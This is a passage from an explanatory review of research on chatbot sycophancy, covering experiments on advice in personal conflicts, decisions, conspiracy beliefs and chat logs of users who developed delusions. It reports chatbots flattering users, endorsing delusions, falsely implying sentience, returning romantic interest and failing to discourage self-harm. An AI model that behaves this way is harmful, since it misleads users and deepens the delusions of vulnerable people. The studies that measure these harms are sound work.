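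Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. If the chatbot never suggests that Martin may have been in a hurry, Ruth has one less reason to doubt her reading of his email. Cheng and colleagues suggest this as one way the replies might discourage people from making up, but they found it in an exploratory analysis and didn't test it separately.

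No one knows who was really to blame in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. A participant may have been right to feel more justified, because some people apologize too readily. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so participants in the two groups should have been about equally to blame on average. A one-point difference between the groups' average ratings must then come from the chatbots, and the two averages can't both be accurate.

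### What the agreeable chatbot is compared with

It is harder to tell whether the endorsing or the disapproving chatbot changed people's views of themselves. Percentage differences reported by Cheng and colleagues imply that people who got an endorsing reply rated themselves a little above 5 on average for being in the right in all three experiments. Those who got a disapproving reply averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined disputes and 4.2 in the live chats. The effect was smaller in the live chats mainly because people who were criticised there rated themselves higher. They may have defended themselves more because the behaviour was really their own.

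The experiments can't show how much the agreeable chatbot made people more self-righteous and how much the critical one made them humbler. Suppose that Ruth would rate herself 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. The difference is due to the agreeable chatbot if she would have said 4.2 without talking to either, to the critical one if she would have said 5.2, and to both if her answer would have been in between. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took a neutral reply as agreement.

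Rathje and colleagues' control group talked about pets instead of politics. Compared with that group, flattery increased extremity by 2.68 points and disagreement reduced it by 2.28. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen a gap of almost 5 points and could have attributed all of it to flattery, when nearly half came from disagreement. The same could be true of personal conflicts, but Cheng and colleagues' data don't show whether it is. Rathje and colleagues' control group still talked with a chatbot, whereas *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares chatting with a control condition directly. It also tests a chatbot's ordinary behaviour separately from a version made more sycophantic.

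Cheng and colleagues built their own agreeable chatbot for the live chats and checked that it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the models of the time, which included GPT-4o, but it may be a poorer one for newer models that push back more often. Few people use a chatbot like their critical one, which reliably disapproved of the user.

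All three teams also relied mostly on what participants said at the end of a single short session. Someone who rates herself highly just after being praised may still apologize to her brother that evening. The written apologies are closer to behaviour, but participants did not have to send them. Later ratings would show whether the change lasts.

### Going back to the chatbot that agrees

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated agreeable replies as 9 to 15% better in quality, trusted the adviser more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. This suggests a second loop, which runs from one conversation to the next. When the chatbot confirms Ruth's belief, she becomes surer of it. The chatbot's answer then seems perceptive to her, so she takes her next question to the same chatbot, which confirms her belief about that too. She doesn't go back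 to a critical chatbot that might have corrected her, much as Martin got no second chance after one bad answer in the hot stove example.

A mild preference could shift many users over time. Suppose 10% of an agreeable chatbot's users switch to a candid one each month, and 20% of the candid one's users switch the other way. Two thirds of users will eventually have the agreeable chatbot, whatever the starting shares. The real rates are unknown, because people's ratings of how likely they are to return don't show whether they do.

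Rathje and colleagues found that participants said they preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, and also chose to interact with them. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) offered people a choice of response styles in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A majority chose the sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. If that is what attracts people, telling Ruth that an agreeable chatbot gives worse advice may not put her off.

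The dropout in Batista and Griffiths's experiment may be another sign of the same preference. People whose guesses kept failing were the most likely to leave, and those whose guesses kept succeeding were the least likely. The first group may have left because the random triples confused them, not because being wrong annoyed them. Either way, the chatbot that taught people the most about the rule also had the highest dropout rate.

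Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared three chatbots. The one that opposed participants' views shifted their opinions more than the others did, even though participants trusted it less and thought it communicated worse. Participants who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views expressed more agreement with another person in a later discussion, so the habit of agreeing may carry over into conversations with people. If users are free to choose, however, they will tend to avoid the opposing chatbot and lose whatever benefit it offers.

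Developers can also reinforce the loop, because training on users' ratings rewards agreement. They have a commercial reason not to correct this, since agreement brings users back. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that competition will solve the problem and call for regulators to require behavioural audits before a model's release. Their experiments support the claim that users prefer agreement, but they didn't test how companies respond. User complaints can sometimes lead a developer to reduce flattery, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

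That episode may be better evidence about obvious flattery than about agreement. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which a chatbot changed its opinions to match the user's. People grew suspicious when it added compliments and reassurance, but when it kept a neutral tone, they were less likely to notice the change, and many found it more authentic. If a developer removed the compliments in response to complaints, Ruth's chatbot could therefore still agree with her about Martin, and she could trust it more than before.

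## An experiment in which chatbot advice drew people away from their first inclination

Someone gives Ruth $3 and lets her send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she sends will double, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. She is inclined to send a lot, but talks it over with a chatbot first. If agreeable chatbots push people further the way they already lean, she should send more than she would have without the conversation.

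In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions. The tasks included giving money to a stranger, splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. The researchers used nearly all the tasks in an existing collection, so they couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result.

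Each participant did ten tasks. In each task, they read about a decision, said which of two directions they were leaning in, and then made a final choice. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: choosing straight away, chatting with a standard chatbot first, or chatting with a more sycophantic one first. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and brief, and the more sycophantic one also had to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Half the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2.

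### The gap between people who lean opposite ways

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the difference between the average final choices of people who began with opposite leanings. In a made-up example, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity send $2.00 on average and people who lean towards keeping the money send $0.80, a gap of $1.20. If the two groups send $1.90 and $0.90 after talking to a chatbot, the gap is $1.00, so the chatbot has depolarized their choices by 20 cents. To combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, they divide each gap by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat.

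The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it was agreeable and flattering on average in each of the 30 tasks. Yet the gap between the two groups' choices narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving about half that distance towards the other.

| | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
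| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in the gap | – | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the two chatbots arose because the standard one drew people together. Without the group that had no chat, it might have looked as though the more sycophantic one drove them apart.

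The group without a chatbot also controls for second thoughts. People often back away from a hasty first inclination, and comparing each person's leaning with her final choice would have attributed those changes to the chatbot. Everyone stated a leaning and could reconsider it, so second thoughts should have narrowed the gap equally in all three conditions.

The 0.22 figure partly reflects three tasks that offered only two options, such as whether to pay for a vote. Someone who leans towards voting can't do more than vote, so the chatbot can hardly push her further, and any change of mind narrows the gap. When the researchers measured people's certainty about which option was right instead of their choices, the narrowing fell to between 0.13 and 0.14, which was still too large to be chance.

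Of the 30 estimates, 25 showed some narrowing, and ten of these were significant at a lenient 10% threshold. By the same standard, the chatbot widened the differences between people in one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance alone would probably produce one or two such results.

### Accuracy and certainty

On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.04 or 0.10, depending on the analysis, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

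Participants also said how certain they were that they had made the best decision. The standard chatbot raised certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people had learned something. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more, by 0.17 and 0.19 respectively, and seems to have helped accuracy less. A rise in certainty is therefore weak evidence of learning, particularly in the tasks where nobody can check the answer.

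Participants also rated how sure they were that the right choice lay on one side of a dividing line, such as $1.50 when sending money. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot did polarize people, leaving the two groups' confidence about 0.12 standard deviations further apart than without a chatbot. The standard chatbot didn't widen the difference. The extra sycophancy thus barely changed people's choices but made them surer that their first leaning had been right. This resembles the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found after political conversations with a flattering chatbot.

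### How agreeable advice can change someone's mind

Ruth leans towards sending a lot because she wants to be generous and knows the money will double. Suppose the chatbot favours her side about as much as the standard chatbot did, giving her five arguments for sending a lot and three against. She may already have thought of four of the five but none of the three, in which case she has heard one new reason to send a lot and three new reasons not to. If the arguments are equally strong, she should send less than she had planned.

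Conlon and Schwardmann favour this explanation. People tend to overlook considerations on the other side, so new information can outweigh an agreeable presentation. The explanation works only if Ruth gives little weight to arguments she has already taken into account. If she treated all eight arguments as new, she would double count the ones she already knew and send more. A more sycophantic chatbot might give her seven arguments for and two against. If she already knew five of the seven, she would have two new arguments on each side and wouldn't change how much she sends.

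The researchers also suggest that a little validation may make people more willing to listen to an objection, or that people may expect chatbots to be agreeable and so discount their agreement. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from the first, and all three could be true.

People seem to have learned something useful, since their accuracy improved and the balance of arguments predicted their choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did. The gap also narrowed more (0.36 against 0.19) among people who had got a comprehension question wrong and so perhaps had more to learn, but that difference could be due to chance.

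Conlon and Schwardmann consider several rival explanations. The flattery might have been so obvious that it made people rethink their position. But then the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap further, and it did the opposite. Or the chatbot might have confused people, which can narrow a gap when choices are near the end of a scale. For example, if 90% of people follow their leaning on a yes-or-no question, and one in ten then switches at random, the gap between the two groups' rates of saying yes falls from 80 percentage points to 64. But confusion should also have made people less accurate, and most choices weren't near the end of the scale.

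It is harder to rule out that three extra minutes of thought helped. The more sycophantic chats lasted just as long and barely narrowed the gap, so time can't be the whole explanation. But thinking could still have drawn people together in both kinds of chat, with the extra sycophancy pushing them apart again. Adding a group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons, without a chatbot, would help to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of advice.

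### Experts, other models and frequent users

Most of the experts surveyed did not predict this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 experts, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science. While 84.7% correctly predicted that the standard chatbot would be sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that it would drive people's choices further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this effect. Most of the others who expected depolarization thought that sycophancy would backfire. The survey can't show that the experiment was right, but it makes it less likely that the researchers chose tasks in which nobody would have expected harm.

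To see whether their chatbot was typical, the researchers sent the opening messages from the experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The experiment's standard chatbot was more sycophantic than 35 of these models, and its more sycophantic version exceeded all 54. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend after 2024. The comparison used only first replies, so it may have missed differences that appear later in a conversation. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 behaved similarly for the first few turns before they diverged.

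The two models in the experiment also differed in ways the averages don't show. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.2, the newer model, narrowed the gap somewhat more than GPT-4o. When one sentence was added telling the models to build the user's confidence, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.1 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 no longer narrowed it at all. Users can type such a sentence themselves.

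Participants didn't seem to want more sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference was borderline. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an agreeable adviser to one that disapproved of them. In this experiment, even the standard chatbot usually took the user's side, so the results are compatible if people like some agreement but gain nothing from more.

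People who used AI at least once a week moved closer together by 0.26 standard deviations after talking to the standard chatbot, compared with 0.10 for less frequent users. Frequent users may have become better at getting useful information from a chatbot, or they may trust it more. But this group includes both people who use a chatbot once a week and people who talk to one for hours each night, so we can't infer much about the heaviest users from this result.

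### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Participants had held their leanings for only a minute or two, but earlier research had already shown that a chatbot can also weaken beliefs people held beforehand. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

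In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later report two experiments, with 2,193 people in total, that tested which part of the conversation mattered. In the second, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single tailored message produced about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

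In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Shortening the replies, presenting the chat as a debate, and warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points.

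These results count against the idea that conspiracy believers are closed to evidence. People with little trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points, and so did many people who said the theory was important to their view of the world. But the average believer still believed the theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

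Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the result also holds when people think they are talking to a human. A separate research group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being seen as AI, rather than because of it. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a chatbot less persuasive if they had been led to see it as politically biased.

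The effect is smaller when little is known about an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Discussing the event with a language model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with a static list of the known facts, so tailoring the reply seems to help. A month or two later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting were less inclined to see a conspiracy in a second attempt on his life, but those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious of a later mass shooting.

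The most serious challenge comes from experiments in which chatbots argued the other way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then told a chatbot to argue either for or against it:

| Chatbot | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
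| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Every group in these experiments had a relevant conversation. The researchers assumed that beliefs would not have changed without one, which is reasonable because beliefs changed little after unrelated chats in the earlier work.

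The chatbot's power to persuade thus depends only partly on the truth. Requiring the chatbot to make accurate claims removed about two thirds of its harmful effect and little of its helpful one. The remaining harmful effect of 4.6 points is still worrying, because an automated fact-check rated only 6% of that chatbot's claims false, compared with 91% of the conspiracy theories. Mostly accurate claims, chosen to support one side, still led people towards false conclusions, much as Chandra and colleagues' model of a factual sycophant predicts.

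Encouragingly, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused instructions to promote a conspiracy. But a model that refuses such instructions may not detect when a user has misled herself.

### How far these results reach

These experiments don't directly contradict the ones in which chatbots made people surer of themselves, because they asked different questions:

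| Experiments | Compared with | Outcome | What the chatbot supplied | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batista and Griffiths | Other versions of the chatbot | Confidence and success on a number puzzle | Two examples, sometimes chosen to fit the guess | About five minutes |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Political attitudes | Facts, validation or criticism | One short chat |
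| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that disapproved | Feeling in the right, willingness to make up | A verdict based on the user's own account | One reply or eight turns |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Choices, mostly with real money at stake | Arguments on both sides, more of them favourable | Up to four minutes |
| Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* | A chat about something unrelated | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Evidence against the belief | One message or a short chat |

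The information supplied probably explains most of the disagreement. A chatbot can give a user information about taxes, stock funds and the moon landings that doesn't depend on what she believes, even while agreeing with her. Depolarization is less likely when the user is the main source of the evidence, as Ruth is when she asks about Martin.

What an experiment finds also depends on which outcome it measures. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became surer of their choices after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, but didn't change them. The experiment would therefore have found harm if it had measured only certainty, but not if it had measured only choices.

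About 86% of opening messages in the experiment used the researchers' wording unedited, which described the user as only "leaning" one way. Dubois and colleagues found that chatbots become more sycophantic as users express more certainty, so someone who states flatly that her colleague is hostile may get a more one-sided reply than these participants did. The tasks were also new to most participants, so they had few settled views to defend and could probably learn a lot from the advice.

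Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could do more harm where identity or self-image is at stake. The moral tasks in their experiment, such as sharing money with a stranger, come closest to such cases. On those tasks, the standard chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. This result doesn't differ significantly from the result for the other tasks, but it is too imprecise to show that the chatbot drew people together on moral questions.

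The conspiracy experiments did involve beliefs that mattered to people, but the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against those beliefs. A believer using an ordinary chatbot gives it no such instruction, and in Rathje and colleagues' study, a chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were.

An average can also hide rare cases. If a chatbot drew nearly everyone slightly towards the middle but pushed one person in a thousand deep into a false belief, the average result of an experiment with 1,500 people would almost certainly still show depolarization. Short chats about ten different decisions also can't show what happens when someone discusses the same belief every night with a chatbot that has already agreed with her many times.

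## Chat logs of users who developed delusions

A team led from Stanford University collected chat logs from 19 people who reported that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such users, and others had appeared in news stories about delusions that chatbots had reinforced. Most experiments with chatbots, by contrast, last a few minutes, and the participants usually have little at stake.

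The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One person exchanged about 121,000 messages over 583 days, roughly 200 a day. The two heaviest users account for nearly half the collection. About half the logs contain a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discuss the chatbot being sentient.

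### What the messages contained

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something that a user or a chatbot might do in a message, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be conscious or explaining away contrary evidence. A language model read every message, with a few earlier ones for context, and scored from 0 to 10 how clearly the message showed each behaviour. The researchers counted a behaviour as present if its score reached a cutoff.

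To check these labels, people read 560 of the messages. The language model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 between the model and the human majority and 0.61 among the human raters. The model missed only 8 of the 191 cases that the human majority identified, but the majority rejected 116 of the 299 that the model flagged, so the rates below are probably too high.

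| Behaviour | Share of that party's messages | Flags that most human raters accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |

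Each percentage is an average of the 19 people's rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate it. The figure for grand significance, which covers messages telling users that their ideas would change the world or that they had a spiritual destiny, is the least reliable. If human raters rejected the same proportion of flags throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12%, though 13 messages are far too few to confirm this.

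More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one marker of sycophancy. But the markers include ordinary encouragement, such as "You're on the right track", and restating what the user said. A chatbot helping someone with a job application might do both in most of its replies. The researchers had no logs from similar users who weren't harmed, so the figure can't show that the harmed users received more flattery.

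After a user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the user within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Certain messages were also associated with longer conversations. When either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative position. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The comparison shows that these messages occur in longer conversations, but not that they keep people talking. Halfway through a conversation, for example, the number of messages still to come depends only on its total length. The same pattern would appear if people needed a long time to reach the point of expressing romantic interest.

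### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues used the same logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. They labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then estimated how earlier endorsements changed the chance of later ones. Influence could run along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones.

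In their model, each delusional message raises the log-odds that a later message will be delusional too. This push fades with time. After k turns it is

β × e^(−λk)

where β is the strength of the pathway and λ is how fast its influence decays. Only the turns of the party on the receiving end count towards k. Pushes from several messages add up, so if the source sends a delusional message every turn, their total rises towards a limit of

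β / (e^λ − 1)

The logarithms are natural, so a push of 0.69 doubles the odds. The strengths and decay rates in the table are the researchers' estimates for an average participant, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Pathway | Strength, β | Decay rate, λ | Push after 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns | Limit if repeated every turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
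| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.24 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 4.0 |

Suppose a user announces that he has discovered how to travel faster than light, in a conversation where nobody has endorsed a delusion before. Without the announcement, the chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion would be about 7% (log-odds of −2.56). The announcement adds 0.59 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 12%. For the reply after that, it adds only 0.13, and the chance falls to 8%.

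When the chatbot makes the announcement instead, the user's chance of endorsing a delusion rises from about 5% to 9% in his next message and is still 7% in the one after. The user therefore affects the chatbot slightly more than the chatbot affects the user on the first turn, but less from the second turn onwards.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp, brief changes in the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasts longer. The difference in duration is well supported, because the margins of error for the two decay rates are narrow and far apart. The difference in initial strength is not well supported. The user's average effect on the chatbot is estimated at 2.57, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.16 to 8.31. This interval includes zero, although the paper describes the influence on all four pathways as significant. The effect also varies widely between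 people. Taken literally, the estimated spread implies that for about a quarter of users, endorsing a delusion made the chatbot less likely to endorse one. With only 19 participants, the true average could easily be well above or below 2.57.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest cumulative effect, raising the log-odds of delusion by an average of 1.08 across all its messages, compared with 0.25 from the user's messages. About a quarter of the time, the chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4. Each other pathway reached that level less than 4% of the time. Once the chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 messages, compared with five for the user's influence on the chatbot.

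The table's last column helps explain this. When both parties have endorsed delusions in every recent message, the chatbot's next reply has about a 90% chance of doing the same. If the user then writes a message that endorses no delusion, the chance falls only to about 83%, because the chatbot's earlier replies influence its next reply far more than the user's latest message does. A user who begins to doubt a theory may therefore get a reply that defends it.

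Chandra and colleagues' model of sycophancy leaves this out. Developers have worked to make chatbots more consistent with their own earlier messages, which is usually helpful, for example in a long discussion of someone's tax return. Mehta and colleagues point out that this consistency can do harm once a conversation has gone wrong, and recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from their own bad messages as well as from the user's.

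The chatbot's apparent influence on itself may instead reflect the topic of conversation. Suppose a user and a chatbot discuss a recipe, then an hour later spend 200 messages developing a theory of waves and consciousness. Most of the chatbot's replies about the theory will probably endorse it, while few of its replies about the recipe will have endorsed anything odd. The model would attribute the long run of delusional replies to the chatbot's influence on itself, even if they resembled one another only because they shared a topic. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the chatbot's earlier replies with sober ones, keep the user's messages the same, and see what the chatbot writes next.

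### Prediction and cause

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influenced users by comparing their full model with a version that removed the pathway from chatbot to user. Both versions included the user's influence on the chatbot and each party's influence on itself. The full model fitted the logs better, by far more than chance would explain (a likelihood ratio statistic of 3,007.66 for three extra parameters, p < 0.001).

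Economists call this kind of result Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's future, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own past. Despite the name, Granger causality is about prediction and doesn't establish that one series causes the other. For example, barometer readings improve a forecast based only on earlier rain, but the barometer doesn't cause the rain.

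The logs also contain about 181,000 user messages, so even a small effect could produce a tiny p-value. Dividing the improvement in fit by that number shows that adding the chatbot's pathway made each user message only about 0.8% more probable on average. Other factors therefore determined much of whether a user's next message endorsed a delusion.

The logs also leave out events that could affect both parties' messages. Suppose a user who has stopped sleeping tells the chatbot that numbers have been following him. It replies that the numbers are a message meant for him, and he agrees. If the language model labeling the logs marks his first message as odd but not delusional, the chatbot will appear to have endorsed a delusion before the user did. But lack of sleep may have caused both his first message and his agreement.

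Labelling errors could exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Random errors would usually hide a real connection, but these may not be random, because the language model that labelled the messages could use earlier messages to interpret an ambiguous one. If a user writes only "Yes, exactly", the label depends on what the chatbot has just said. A grandiose reply from the chatbot could therefore make the user's next message look delusional when he was being polite.

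Labels for single messages can also miss a gradual change. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that in chatbot evaluations, every reply can look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone becoming psychotic.

Even perfect labels would only describe what users wrote, which can differ from what they believed. The researchers tried to exclude fiction and jokes, but a user who plays along with a story may write the same things as one who believes it. A user may also become so sure of a delusion that he no longer needs to discuss it, in which case fewer of his messages would be labeled delusional as his conviction grew.

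The study included only people who reported harm. If a thousand people received the same grandiose replies and 980 dismissed them, those 980 would be missing from the logs. The estimated effect of the chatbot on the user therefore probably overstates its effect on people in general. The sample also can't show how common such harm is.

### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

A competing explanation is that the delusion was already developing and the chatbot supplied its subject matter. People developing psychosis found hidden messages in newspapers and radio broadcasts long before chatbots existed. A person might talk to a chatbot for ten hours a day because he is becoming manic, and its replies would resemble his delusions because it copies what he says.

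The logs fit poorly with the simplest version of this account, in which the chatbot only copies the user. The chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user wrote next even after taking the user's own earlier messages into account, which shouldn't happen if it was only copying. In some logs the chatbot also seems to have resisted correction on its own. When one user brought it articles and other people's accounts as evidence against AI sentience, it dismissed them.

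A more careful version is still possible, in which the illness develops in ways that the labels don't capture and affects both parties' messages. Many of the participants may have been vulnerable. In 15 of the 19 logs, the language model flagged at least five messages in which the user reported having a mental disorder, diagnosed or not. Human raters accepted only six of the ten such flags they checked under the final cutoff, so the true number of users who reported a disorder is uncertain.

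*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* cites evidence that a disproportionate number of reported cases of AI-related psychosis are first episodes. Chatbots could be making people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, but some of the people in these cases would have had their first episode around the same time without a chatbot.

The two accounts could both be partly right. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Peters and colleagues, in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychotic symptoms. The patients stood out more for how much time they spent on their ideas, how firmly they believed them and how much distress the ideas caused. A chatbot that keeps returning to a theory and defending it might increase someone's preoccupation and conviction without introducing the idea. This is a plausible interpretation of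 the logs, but the researchers didn't measure preoccupation or conviction directly.

A sudden change in the chatbot, unrelated to the user, would provide better evidence. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was such a change, and it lasted only a few days. If users' delusional messages became more common on those days and less common afterwards, a developing illness alone would be an unlikely explanation, since 19 people's illnesses wouldn't worsen and ease with the update. But with so few people and days, the comparison might be too noisy to be conclusive.

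### Replaying the logs to newer models

The chatbot's side of the loop is easier to test, because researchers can change the conversation and see how the next reply differs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 passages from the logs of 18 participants to newer models. Most passages were up to 20 messages long. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote its own reply. The researchers scored this reply and then discarded it, so the next test still followed the original log.

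Delusional content, which includes claims of sentience and mystical themes, appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked these passages because the chatbots behaved badly in them. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%, so comparing GPT-5.4 with the original replies would exaggerate how much newer models have improved, although the drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large. The replay may also have left out things that made the original chatbot worse, such as hidden instructions or its memory of other conversations.

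Newer or larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo. In the Claude family, the share of replies expressing a personal bond or similar sentiments rose from 13.6% in Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the larger Opus 4.7. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference.

Moore and colleagues then added more of the earlier conversation before each passage. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 messages raised the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because the passage and the user's last message stayed the same, this is stronger evidence about cause than the original logs, at least for how the conversation affects the chatbot.

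Longer histories contain more delusional replies for the model to continue, so the researchers also estimated the effect of length after controlling for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier chatbot messages. Every 100 extra messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of a personal bond by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The chatbot's earlier behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of length. The user's own messages, which are also part of the model's input, may contribute. Sycophancy didn't clearly rise with length, so keeping conversations short may do less to prevent flattery than to prevent the chatbot from sharing a user's delusions.

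A serious limitation of replays is that the model being tested continues a conversation that another chatbot led astray. GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point on its own, or might have reached it differently. The results show how well a model recovers from such a conversation, but not how often it would lead one astray itself.

### Starting a new conversation

If a chatbot's own earlier messages help sustain a delusion, removing them should reduce the problem. *The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates that in a long conversation full of delusional messages, the chatbot's next reply has about a 90% chance of endorsing a delusion. If the user opens a new conversation with the same claim, the chance is 12%.

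But that comparison relies on the assumption that nothing carries over between conversations, since the researchers reset all influence to zero whenever a new one began. The assumption could fail if the chatbot has a memory feature that stores notes about the user or looks up earlier chats. Moore and colleagues didn't test memory systems, and say these could substantially change how a chatbot behaves.

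Users can also carry the history into new chats themselves. Some participants devised rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot back in each new conversation and to check that it was the same one. One user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into several conversations, revising it along the way. Someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious friend may hear advice to start a new chat as advice to abandon or even kill it.

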